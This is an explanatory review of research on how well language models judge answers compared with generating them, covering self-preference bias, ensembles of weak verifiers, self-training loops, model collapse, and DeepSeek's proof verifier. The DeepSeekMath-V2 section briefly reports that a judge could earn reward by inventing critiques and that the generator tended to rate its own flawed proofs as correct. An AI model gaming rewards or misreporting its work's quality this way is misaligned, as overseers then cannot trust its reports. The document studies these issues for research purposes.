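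The same 4B model judged mathematics much better than puzzles. Depending on the instructions, its verdicts were 81–89% accurate on competition problems and 53–60% accurate on Knights and Knaves. The mathematics scores are less impressive than they look, because the model solves about 76% of such problems, so a judge that accepted every answer could have scored nearly that much. The difference still fits the suggestion that models judge best where they have seen many examples of judging. But training the model on its own verdicts about a large set of mixed reasoning problems helped less than training on the puzzles, raising its accuracy only from 75.8% to 77.4% on one mathematics test and leaving it unchanged on another. Some of the training problems were proofs or open questions, where a flawed argument can look convincing.

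### How the judge is asked, and for what

A model's accuracy as a judge also depends on the wording of its instructions. In the Knights and Knaves tests, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma was 68% accurate with instructions written for the puzzles and 90% accurate with one set of general instructions, though the sample had only 60 questions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found a similar effect with human-graded proofs. Smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading models, but up to 25% less consistent. An automated search for better instructions produced a combination of specialised prompts that let Qwen3.5-35B judge as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller model was already able to judge the proofs this well, but did not do so reliably when given a general request for a verdict.

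*Blind Spots* (2026) compared small and leading models on tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Sampling more attempts greatly reduced the difference in how many tasks they could solve at least once. But when both chose from the same pool of attempts, the small models were still much worse at finding the successful ones. The judges had only a written record of each attempt, so a judge that could run its own tests on the result might do better.

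Which ability looks stronger can also depend on what the judge is asked. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models are better at judging one proposed answer than at listing every acceptable answer in advance, and that their lists leave out valid answers. If developers use such a list to mark training answers, the program penalises correct answers that are missing from it. The paper also discusses an earlier study in which models were better at writing software tests than at deciding which tests were correct. This may be because a model writing a test can choose a case with an obvious result, while a model judging one must assess whatever case it is given.

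### Do models favour their own answers?

Models often rate their own answers higher than other judges do, but the size of the effect varies widely, and some models underrate themselves. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) reports differences from −38% to +90%.

A model may score its own answers highly because they are better than the others, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out, and not because it is biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each judge's scores with independent verdicts on the same answers. Even when a model overrates its own wrong answer, the cause may not be bias, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it.

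*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates this inability from favouritism. It takes a question that the judge answered wrongly and another model answered correctly, and measures how likely the judge is to vote for its own wrong answer. It then replaces that answer with a third model's wrong answer and measures again. It counts only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

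On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35% of the time, only 6.5 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers 30% of the time, 6.5 points less often than for other models'. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, mostly with older models, about half of the reported cases of self-preference were no longer statistically significant.

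Some bias remained. On a test of general helpfulness, the excess grew from 4.9 points for Qwen2.5 7B to 11.9 points for the 32B version. That test has no answer key, so a majority of three other models decided which answers were worse. Part of the excess could therefore reflect a difference in taste rather than bias.

A model that adds the same bonus to all its own answers still ranks them in the same order. The bonus matters when answers from several models compete, or when an answer has to reach a fixed score. Song and colleagues found that every model they tested gave its own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. It is a bigger problem for self-training if a model can't judge answers to the questions it gets wrong, because those are the questions where filtering could help most.

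Using another model as the judge may not remove the bias either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. In nine of 12 pairings of different models based on Qwen, the judge favoured the other model's output.

### Combining several weak judges

Judging methods that make different mistakes can work better together than alone. Song and colleagues found that a model's verdicts from different methods were only weakly correlated. When they kept only the answers that passed three methods, the gap for Qwen-2 72B rose from 2.5 points with the best single method to 3.7.

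Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined up to 33 reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver. Weaver turns each judge's scores into votes for or against an answer and drops the least useful judges. It then estimates how often each remaining judge accepts correct and incorrect answers, and gives more accurate judges' votes more weight.

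Weaver makes these estimates from how often the judges agree, almost without an answer key. Suppose that 40% of answers are correct, and that two judges each accept 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Each judge then accepts half of all answers. If their errors are independent, both accept the same answer 31% of the time, compared with 25% for two judges who each accept half at random. With many judges, the agreement rates for all the pairs provide enough equations to estimate each judge's accuracy. Weaver also needs an estimate of the share of answers that are correct, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues took from labels for about 1% of the questions.

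Weaver was tested on 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each question. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

| Way of selecting an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| The model checks its own answers | 66.9% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
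| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

A perfect judge would have added 23.5 points to the accuracy of the first answer. Weaver added 19.3 points, and the plain average added less than one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the 4.2 points that Weaver did not gain the "generation–verification gap", so in their sense a smaller gap is better.

The weights matter because the judges differ. Individual judges' success rates varied by up to 37.5 points, and in a plain average the poor judges can outweigh the good ones. On the mathematics questions, the plain average scored 75.4%, below the 78.0% for the first answer. Iyengar's majority vote of eight judges also weighted them equally, and it did not help with mathematics either.

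Weaver is much stronger evidence for combining judges than for self-improvement. When the model checked its own answers, it did slightly worse than its first answer. The gain came from other models, including reward models with their own training data. The system takes far more compute to run than a simple vote, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate its judgments and kept nearly all the accuracy.

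Weaver's main weakness is that it assumes judges make independent errors. If several judges all prefer long answers, they will often agree, and Weaver may rate them as more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional judge helped less than the one before, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also had trouble with a set of very difficult competition problems because so few of the answers were correct. Drawing more answers helped by adding correct ones, but Weaver still had to find them among many more wrong ones.

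## How does imitating outputs shrink the judge's advantage?

If a poet spends a year studying which lines an editor keeps, the poet's drafts improve and the editor finds less to cut, though the editor's judgement is no worse. The poet could also learn to write convincing sonnets by copying sonnets, without learning to tell which ones work. Language models learn both ways. Developers first train them to imitate a huge amount of finished human writing, and may then train them on selected answers of their own.

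### Learning to produce without learning to assess

Most people can appreciate a kind of work long before they can produce it at an expert level. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed that models differ because they learn to reproduce expert-looking outputs directly, so their ability to generate may outgrow their understanding of what they generate. Under this hypothesis, if a person and a model generate equally well on some task, the person will understand the results better. Because this compares models with people, a model could fit the hypothesis and still judge better than it generates.

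West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest language models at the time, on 13 sets of tasks such as dialogue, summarisation and everyday reasoning. The models wrote answers and, in a separate test, picked the right answer from a list. On ten of the 13 sets, at least one model wrote better answers than people did but was worse at picking the right one, and on seven sets this was true of both models. Subtler wrong options lowered the models' accuracy much more than people's. On one summarisation task, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in small ways.

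In a second experiment, West and colleagues asked models questions about text the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentions only one design. Human readers answered such questions more accurately than the models. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that people would be even more accurate about their own writing.

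Writing answers and picking them were marked differently, so the scores are hard to compare. A written answer counted as correct if crowdworkers found it acceptable, and an open question has many acceptable answers. In the picking test, only one option was correct. A model could therefore score higher at writing because that test was more lenient, although this doesn't explain why people were better at picking. With images, the models that matched pictures to captions were more accurate than the model that drew the pictures, but they did worse than people.

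*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in nine models newer than GPT-4 that reason at length before answering, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. The researchers took correct solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning but kept the right answer. They removed a step, shuffled the steps, deleted a fact from the problem or made the argument circular. The models then graded the solutions, and any grade below full marks counted as noticing the flaw.

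Every model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. But o1 noticed only 25.2% of the flawed solutions, GPT 5 noticed 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, noticed 83.4%. A group of 195 people solved 80.8% of their problems and noticed 74.5% of the flaws. The people had an easier set of problems, which somewhat favors them in the comparison, but their two scores were much closer together than those of most models.

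In one example, a boy has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution reaches the right answer, 20 trucks, by citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. The right answer seems to have made the reasoning look right too. To test this, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had wrongly accepted, and replaced the internal activity produced by the right answer with the activity produced by a wrong one. This changed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts.

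The pattern has therefore weakened but not disappeared. Part of the cause is that a model good at finding answers checks the answer instead of the argument. The size of the effect depends on what counts as a flaw. All the models did poorly at noticing a missing step, but people were close to chance too, and a grader might reasonably consider the missing step too obvious to write down. Sun, Yeo and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards right answers, but they did not test this.

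On other tasks, models still judge better than they generate. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 when they judged proposed answers to one simple type of problem. When they had to list the acceptable answers, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower. Both models still had a large gap between judging and listing on code. Learning by imitation doesn't always make a model better at generating than judging, but it can make good output unreliable evidence of good judgement.

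### What a second round of filtering adds

Training a model on a judge's selections shrinks the gap in a different way. In the earlier example, 40% of a model's answers are correct, and a judge passes 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so 64% of the answers that pass are correct. Now suppose developers train the model until it produces exactly this mix of answers, and then use the same judge to filter again.

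If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, every new answer passes, because the model now produces only answers the judge has already accepted. Accuracy therefore stays at 64%. In the covariance formula for the gap, every answer has the same weight, so weight can't rise with quality and the gap is zero. The judge is no worse than before, but its verdicts can no longer improve this generator.

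If the judge instead makes independent errors each time, it passes 80% of the 64 correct answers in every hundred and 30% of the 36 wrong ones. About 83% of the answers that pass are correct, and further rounds raise accuracy again.

Most real judges fall between these extremes. Suppose a fifth of the original wrong answers contain a mistake the judge never notices, so it always passes them. It passes each of the other wrong answers 12.5% of the time, at random, and each correct answer 80% of the time. In the first round it passes 30% of all wrong answers, so it looks just like the other two judges.

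| Filtering round | Same verdicts every time | Fresh errors every time | Some mistakes never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 64% | 83% | 67% |
| 3 | 64% | 93% | 63% |
| 4 | 64% | 97% | 58% |

The last column falls after the second round because each round removes a fifth of the correct answers by chance but none of the unnoticed mistakes. Those mistakes make up 24% of the answers after one round and 42% after four. The share of answers that pass rises from 50% in the first round to 87% in the fourth, so a developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts would see steady progress while the model got worse.

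### Repeated rounds in practice

Song and colleagues ran this kind of loop on four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, a model answered grade-school mathematics questions, reasoned about whether each answer was right, and learned from the answers it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in large models as in small ones. The result was the same for competition mathematics.

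When the 7-billion-parameter model labelled answers without reasoning first, the gap almost vanished after one round. This method immediately pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%, whereas judging with written reasoning slightly improved accuracy on most questions. With both methods, the loop behaved more like one using the judge that repeats its verdicts than one using the judge that makes fresh errors, which would still have been adding several points in the fourth round.

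A stronger claim is that a model trained only on its better outputs can no longer recognise better ones. The argument is that once everything it writes meets its old standard, it rates all its outputs as equally good and has no source for a higher standard. A program that learns chess by playing against itself doesn't have this problem, because the rules determine who won each game.

Improvement does stall, but later results suggest that judgement needn't decline. The Gemma model that Qi and colleagues trained on its own verdicts about logic puzzles became much better at rejecting wrong solutions. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains a model's generating to agree with its judging. A good answer may have a low probability because there are many other good answers, so the method corrects each answer's score by how likely the model is to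 give that answer when asked for a *wrong* one. The correlation between generating and judging was up to 27 points higher than with the best earlier method. The generator's scores also separated good answers from bad ones better, by up to 7.3 points on a standard measure, and the model judged as well as before or better.

The disagreement between generator and judge therefore disappears. Filtering depends on that disagreement, because a judge can improve a generator's output only by rejecting some of it.

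Generation can also catch up with judging without any filtering. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia because the models had seen the facts often enough to recall them. This can't be the whole explanation, since the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of those questions correctly.

### How quickly the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the whole process with two equations. Let *S* be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and *V* its average uncertainty about the answers it selects after judging several. An answer's uncertainty is high when the model gives that answer a low probability, so lower values count as better. The central assumption is that the difference between the two drives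 all improvement. Without a constant that allows the process to stop early, the equations are

dS/dt = −αk(S − V) and dV/dt = −βk(S − V).

Here *t* is training time, *k* sets the overall speed, and α and β measure how strongly the gap improves the generator and the judge. Sun, Liang and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the generator catches up. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a gap that shrinks exponentially:

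G(t) = G₀ × e^(−k(α − β)t),

where G₀ is the gap at the start. Each round removes the same fraction of whatever gap remains. If the fraction is 40%, a gap of 10 shrinks to 6, then 3.6, then about 2.2. Adding up the generator's improvement over all rounds gives

total improvement = G₀ × α / (α − β).

If the judge doesn't improve at all (β = 0), the generator gains exactly the initial gap. If the judge improves half as fast as the generator, the generator gains twice the initial gap. With the omitted constant restored, training can also stop before the gap closes.

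In experiments with Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, exponential curves closely fitted ten rounds of measurements. The process can be worth running even though it soon levels off. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on competition problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%, and Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 63.1% to 88.7%, both measured on the problems used for training. In a comparison of versions of a one-billion-parameter model, the estimate of α was 146 for a version with little training beyond the basic kind, but only 16 for one that had already been through extra mathematics training and reinforcement learning.

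The good fit is modest evidence for the theory, because many processes that level off look roughly exponential and the equations don't follow from how neural networks learn. The measurements also favour the judge by design, because the judge selects the answer with the lowest uncertainty per piece of text among those that pass. *V* will therefore nearly always be lower than *S*, even if the selected answers aren't correct more often. And if β is almost as large as α, the formula predicts nearly unlimited improvement from any initial gap, which is implausible for a model that receives no new information.

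### Loss of variety

Selection also makes the remaining candidates more alike, so the judge's scores track quality less closely even if the judge stays the same. Suppose that true quality and the judge's score follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, and the generator learns to produce only answers from the top half of the judge's scores. The spread of true quality falls by 23%. The correlation between score and quality falls to 0.63, because the judge has already removed the differences it was best at detecting. For a weaker judge, the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.19.

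Song and colleagues saw variety decline over repeated rounds. The share of questions a model solved at least once in a few attempts rose, but the share it solved at least once in many attempts fell. They suggest that the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers. If a model gives the right answer once in fifty attempts and rejects it, the next version will hardly ever produce that answer, and a better judge used later will have almost no chance to select it.

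Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, studied how much variety matters when the judge is a real test. Six AI models each made 100 attempts to improve a program that trains a small language model. The system ran each changed program and kept the change only if the result improved. An idea counted as novel if it changed a setting, or a combination of settings, that the model hadn't tried before. A new value for a setting it had already changed didn't count.

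Novel ideas made up 37.0% of the attempts but produced 62.8% of the improvement, almost three times as much per attempt as other ideas. Among the changes the system kept, novel ones also helped about three times as much as new values for familiar settings. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of successful changes, at 28%, but tried the fewest new directions. In 64 of its 100 attempts, it adjusted the same settings as in the previous attempt.

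Models that explored more widely also tended to improve the program more, with a correlation of 0.79. But the study covered only six models with 100 attempts each, and a correlation this strong could still arise by chance (p = 0.063). Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether making a model explore more would improve its results. The 62.8% may also partly reflect timing, because the first change to any setting always counts as novel and improvements are easiest to find early on. Still, the test was equally reliable from start to finish, so a model that kept returning to the same few settings was limited by a lack of new candidates rather than by poor judgement.

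### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same question about variety underlies a dispute over whether reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. In this method, a program rewards the model for answers that match an answer key or pass a set of tests. The program is separate from the model, so the model can't use up the program's advantage as a judge by copying its judgments. But the model still learns only from answers it manages to produce.

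In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

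A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They looked at 25 grade-school math problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one of its solutions was sound. They also found that the original models could already produce the kinds of reasoning the trained models used. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

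Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the hardest problems contribute so little. In a common form of this training, the model attempts a problem several times, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average of 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 92% of the time.

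Their solution is to teach a model a few problems at the edge of its ability before reinforcement learning begins. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that it didn't solve in 256 attempts, then trained it on a teacher's worked solutions. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

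Cai and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original limits, but their method also gives the model solutions it couldn't find itself. For ordinary reinforcement learning, their result agrees with that of Yue and colleagues. Stronger evidence for the optimistic view would come from other studies that Cai and colleagues mention, in which longer, carefully controlled training did widen the range of problems a model could solve. Both sides could be right about the training they studied. The main experiments by Yue and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit on what much larger training runs can achieve.

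The disagreement is also partly about what counts as an ability. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, it is useful only to someone who can pick out the one correct solution. Training that raises the rate to one in two helps a great deal in practice, even if it adds nothing by Yue and colleagues' measure. The training does harm later if it has removed rare solutions that a future judge could have selected.

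### Model collapse and verified data

Models lose the most variety when developers repeatedly train each new model on the previous one's outputs without any selection. Rare kinds of output disappear, errors accumulate and quality drops. Researchers call this *model collapse*, and some have warned that it threatens every future model because so much web text is now AI-generated.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that an imperfect judge can prevent model collapse. They trained a small model to estimate the eigenvalues of matrices. Its first choice was within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. A perfect judge choosing among 50 candidates would have been right 60.4% of the time, but selecting by the model's own probabilities gave a good answer only 19.2% of the time, so the model was generating good answers that it couldn't identify. New models trained on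 unselected answers were worse than the original, however much data the researchers used, but those trained on answers selected by an imperfect outside judge could beat it.

They also proved how good a judge has to be in a simplified case, where a learner sorts points into two classes using labels from a faulty generator. Let *p* be the share of labels that are wrong, φ the rate at which the judge passes correct labels, and ψ the rate at which it passes wrong ones. Selection works if

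p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

This is the same as requiring most passing labels to be correct. For the judge that passes 80% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, the limit on the generator's error rate is about 73%, so a generator that is wrong 60% of the time is still within it. A learner with unlimited data becomes perfectly accurate if the error rate is below the limit, but gets every label wrong if it is above.

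The learner in the proof reaches perfect accuracy, while the model in the example stayed at 64% after a second round of filtering, because they learn differently. The model copies the whole mix of accepted answers, including the mistakes. The learner in the proof fits one simple rule to all the labels, so the correct majority outweighs the wrong minority. A language model can do some of each, depending on whether its mistakes are scattered or follow a rule of their own.

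A more capable model can be a worse judge for this purpose. In a test on news summaries written by Llama-2, using the newer Llama-3 to select summaries gave worse results than using Llama-2 itself.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own images. The digits became clearer when an outside judge filtered the images, and degraded badly without one. But they also proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering eventually pulls the generator towards the judge's beliefs. Stricter filtering changes how fast this happens, but not the end result.

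The early gains can therefore reverse. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 2.0, the generator starts at 1.5 and the outputs the judge accepts centre on 2.3. As the generator moves towards 2.3, its error shrinks from 0.5 to zero and then grows to 0.3. Stopping halfway would give the developer a better model than continuing, but the developer would need to know the true value to choose when to stop.

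Gwern (2022) argues in *Model Collapse Won't Happen* that training on the web as a whole is unlikely to cause model collapse. People share the generated images they like and mock the failures, so the generated images on the web have been selected and often come with criticism. Older human work remains available, and there is far more of it than current models have used. Even a consistent mistake, such as badly drawn hands, may do little harm, because a later model can learn it as the style of one generator. The filtering experiments support the argument about selection, but people select images for many reasons besides accuracy. The argument about style applies only when something in the data distinguishes the mistake from good work. A mistake that nobody notices can spread like those in the last column of the filtering table.

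### What restores the gap

An outside check helps most directly, because a test or a proof checker can reject answers that both the generator and its usual judge would accept. The benefit depends on how much information the check supplies that the model lacks. Sun, Liang and colleagues replaced some of their small models' selected answers with answers from the much larger DeepSeek-V3. On competition mathematics, this raised final accuracy by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with self-training alone. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose 0.1 points for Phi and fell 0.8 for Llama. Both models had already reached about 89% there without outside answers, and DeepSeek-V3 scored only 91%. Whether the outside answers came early, late or throughout made little difference.

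A system can be called "self-improving" even if it gets this kind of help. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define self-improvement as repeated improvement without continuous human supervision, and explicitly allow teacher models and outside verifiers. A system that fits their definition may receive new information in every round, so we can infer little about how much it can improve from the quick stall that Song and colleagues measured.

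Fresh data changes what the generator produces. New problems can lead to answers on which the generator and judge disagree again, and worked solutions can introduce approaches the model would almost never have tried. Yi and colleagues review earlier studies in which mixing real data back into each round also slowed collapse. But new problems alone don't correct a biased judge. It will make the same errors on every new set of answers, and the generator will learn them.

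The remaining option is to let the judge learn alongside the generator. In the equations of Sun, Liang and colleagues, a judge that improves half as fast as the generator doubles the total gain, but they assume that the judge improves. A judge that sees only one generator's outputs, and only those already accepted, has little chance to get better at judging that generator. It would learn more from outside feedback on the outputs, including some of the rejected ones.

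## When must judgement be trained before filtering can help?

A young male white-crowned sparrow, a North American songbird, memorises an adult's song in its first summer, months before it can sing anything similar. It starts with a soft, rambling warble and practises until it can closely copy the memorised song. Biologists call the memory a *template* because the bird seems to learn by comparing what it hears itself sing with what it remembers.

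In 1965 the biologist Masakazu Konishi reported experiments that separated a bird's memory of adult song from its ability to hear itself sing. He deafened young sparrows that had already heard adult song but had not begun to practise. The table compares the songs of such birds with those of birds that could hear.

| Heard adult song when young | Could hear itself practise | Adult song |
|---|---|---|
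| Yes | Yes | Close copy of the adult's song |
| No | Yes | Abnormally simple, but with some features of the species |
| Yes | No | Badly distorted, with no trace of the adult's song |

Useful practice takes both a standard and a way to apply it to one's own output. A deafened bird may remember the song perfectly, but practice doesn't help because it can't tell which of its attempts came closest. A bird that grew up in isolation can hear its attempts but has only a crude inborn standard to judge them by.

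Some birds need to hear themselves to maintain their songs even after learning them. The sparrows that Konishi deafened as adults largely kept their songs, but later researchers found that the songs of deafened adult zebra finches slowly deteriorate. In 2007 Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard showed that adult birds can still select among the tiny variations in their songs. A computer played a burst of noise whenever a Bengalese finch sang one syllable at the wrong pitch, and the birds shifted the pitch to avoid the noise. When the noise stopped, the pitch drifted back, so the birds had apparently kept their old standard for the song.

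People also listen and read for years before they produce much, and a poet who has never heard free verse is in roughly the same position as the isolated sparrow. But a sparrow only has to copy a song it has heard, so it never needs to recognise a better one. A poet wants to write a line that nobody has written, so resemblance to a remembered poem isn't enough. White-crowned sparrows also do most of their memorising in their first two months or so, whereas people acquire new tastes all their lives. The birds show that the ability to judge can develop before the ability to produce, and from listening alone, but we learn little from them about how anyone learns to judge original work.

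A developer can test whether a model's judge needs training before filtering starts by collecting some of the generator's candidates, getting an outside check on each, and seeing whether the judge's scores rise with the results. About 85 candidates are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual significance level. If no correlation appears, training the judge is a better use of money than generating more candidates.

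### A judge for mathematical proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem with proofs. Developers had trained models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, but a proof often has no final answer to check, and a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. Models trained in this way often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe this as a missing generation–verification gap and built a judge to create one:

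1. **Experts grade proofs.** The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write and revise proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs. A rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.
2. **The judge learns to grade.** It lists the faults in a proof and then gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score.
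3. **A second judge checks the faults.** The first judge could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the reasons. Experts therefore graded its critiques too, and the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* to do the same. Its verdict became part of the first judge's reward.
4. **The generator learns from the judge.** The judge's score for each proof is now the generator's main reward.
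5. **Extra judging produces new labels.** As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot. The system reads each new proof many times, labels it according to the faults it confirms, and uses these labels to retrain the judge.

The generator also had trouble judging itself. It could repair a proof when the separate judge pointed out a fault, but when it had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct. Shao and colleagues therefore made self-assessment part of its reward:

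reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

A generator scores 0 if it writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect, 0.24 if it rates the worthless proof correctly and explains why accurately, and 1 if it writes a perfect proof and rates it correctly. Reporting a fault accurately therefore raises the score a little, and finding and fixing the fault before answering raises it much more.

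The judge can label its own training data in the fifth step because many readings catch faults that a single reading misses. If one reading has a 10% chance of catching a subtle flaw, at least one of 64 independent readings will catch it about 99.9% of the time. More readings also produce more false alarms, so the meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times and a majority decides. Confirming a fault is easier than finding one. If enough of the critiques that give the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score. If no reading turns up a genuine fault, the proof gets a score of 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. Retraining on these labels is a form of distillation, since it teaches the judge to catch in one reading what previously took many.

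If the judge never notices a proof's flaw, though, the proof gets a label of 1 no matter how many times the judge reads it, and retraining teaches the judge that such proofs are correct. Human labels were the main protection against this. Experts graded the first proofs and critiques, then continued to label proofs with the help of the judge's critiques. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labelling replaced the experts completely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with the experts' judgements but give no figure. Even excellent agreement would cover only the kinds of proof that the experts looked at.

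The results were strong for November 2025. By the experts' marking, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. It did less well on China's 2024 olympiad, solving four of six problems and part of a fifth. These scores took a great deal of computation. The model started by writing 64 proofs for each problem and checking each proof 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

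The experts' marking also tested the judge. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 readings, and where the model failed, it had usually identified the real faults in its own proof. This is better evidence than the comparisons marked by DeepSeek's own judge, such as one in which the model scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-level problems. A generator trained against a judge has an obvious advantage when the same judge marks the test. No experiment kept the judge fixed while the generator improved, so the results don't show how much retraining the judge contributed.

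### Learning from ideas that someone has tested

A mathematician can find a fault in a proof by reading it, but a new method for analysing data may look sensible and still work badly. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a judge on the results of running such methods. The Stanford study, named after Campbell's theory, treats producing ideas and choosing between them as tasks that need different information.

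Five open models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot proposed methods for 12 tasks, which included ranking genes, planning a spacecraft's route to Saturn, detecting anomalies in data tables and predicting activity in a fish's brain. Each model first read some information about the task, searched the scientific literature, and wrote down an idea and a paper that had inspired it. In a separate step, the model read the full task and turned the idea into a program, which the researchers ran and scored.

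The experiment varied how much information each model received before proposing ideas. For each task, Claude Opus 5 wrote four summaries that revealed different amounts of information, and each model produced 112 proposals from each summary. Xu and colleagues scored creativity with Simonton's formula, which multiplies originality, usefulness and surprise, but they measured usefulness by running the program instead of asking its creator. Originality depended on how many of the 112 proposals expressed the same idea. An idea that appeared once scored 1, and one that appeared ten times scored about 0.51. A language model judged how surprising it would be if the idea worked.

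The table compares five ways of asking for ideas. Its creativity and usefulness scores are for the top 1% of proposals, about one in each set of 112. The other two columns are averages over all proposals.

| Instructions to the model | Top creativity | Top usefulness | Originality | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions, limited task information | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.955 | 0.713 |
| New instructions, full task information | 0.462 | 0.524 | 0.926 | 0.609 |
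| Look for analogies | 0.429 | 0.508 | 0.914 | 0.492 |
| Search other fields | 0.369 | 0.531 | 0.871 | 0.263 |
| Search for the most helpful papers | 0.117 | 0.530 | 0.598 | 0.104 |

Withholding information clearly made the ideas more varied and less obvious. Xu and colleagues explain that a detailed description draws every attempt towards the same familiar methods. The effect on usefulness is much less certain. The best proposals were 0.047 more useful with limited information than with full information, but the standard error of each figure is about 0.04, so chance could easily explain the difference. In the last row, simply asking for the most helpful papers produced a best proposal about as useful as most of the others, but the creativity score was only 0.117 because many attempts had similar ideas and few were surprising.

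Five researchers with PhD-level training broadly supported the automatic scores. They agreed with 84% of the language model's decisions to match two ideas and 73% of its decisions to separate them. They also rated the proposals without knowing which method had produced each one, and judged those from the new instructions less obvious than those from the search for analogies (3.64 against 2.97 on a five-point scale).

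The judge, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, then chose which proposals to test. It read the task and the proposed program and produced a single score. Xu and colleagues trained it on 40,733 proposals whose results they already knew. They repeatedly paired a proposal from the most useful 5% with one from the rest and adjusted the model to give the better one a higher score. They did not train it to rank the other proposals against each other, because only the best ones mattered.

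Among 5,783 new proposals, discarding the lowest-scoring half kept 82% of the most useful 5% and 79% of the most creative 5%. Discarding half at random would keep 50% of each group. Filtering by score thus raises the share of top proposals among those left to test from 5% to about 8%, so a researcher with a fixed testing budget finds roughly 64% more of them.

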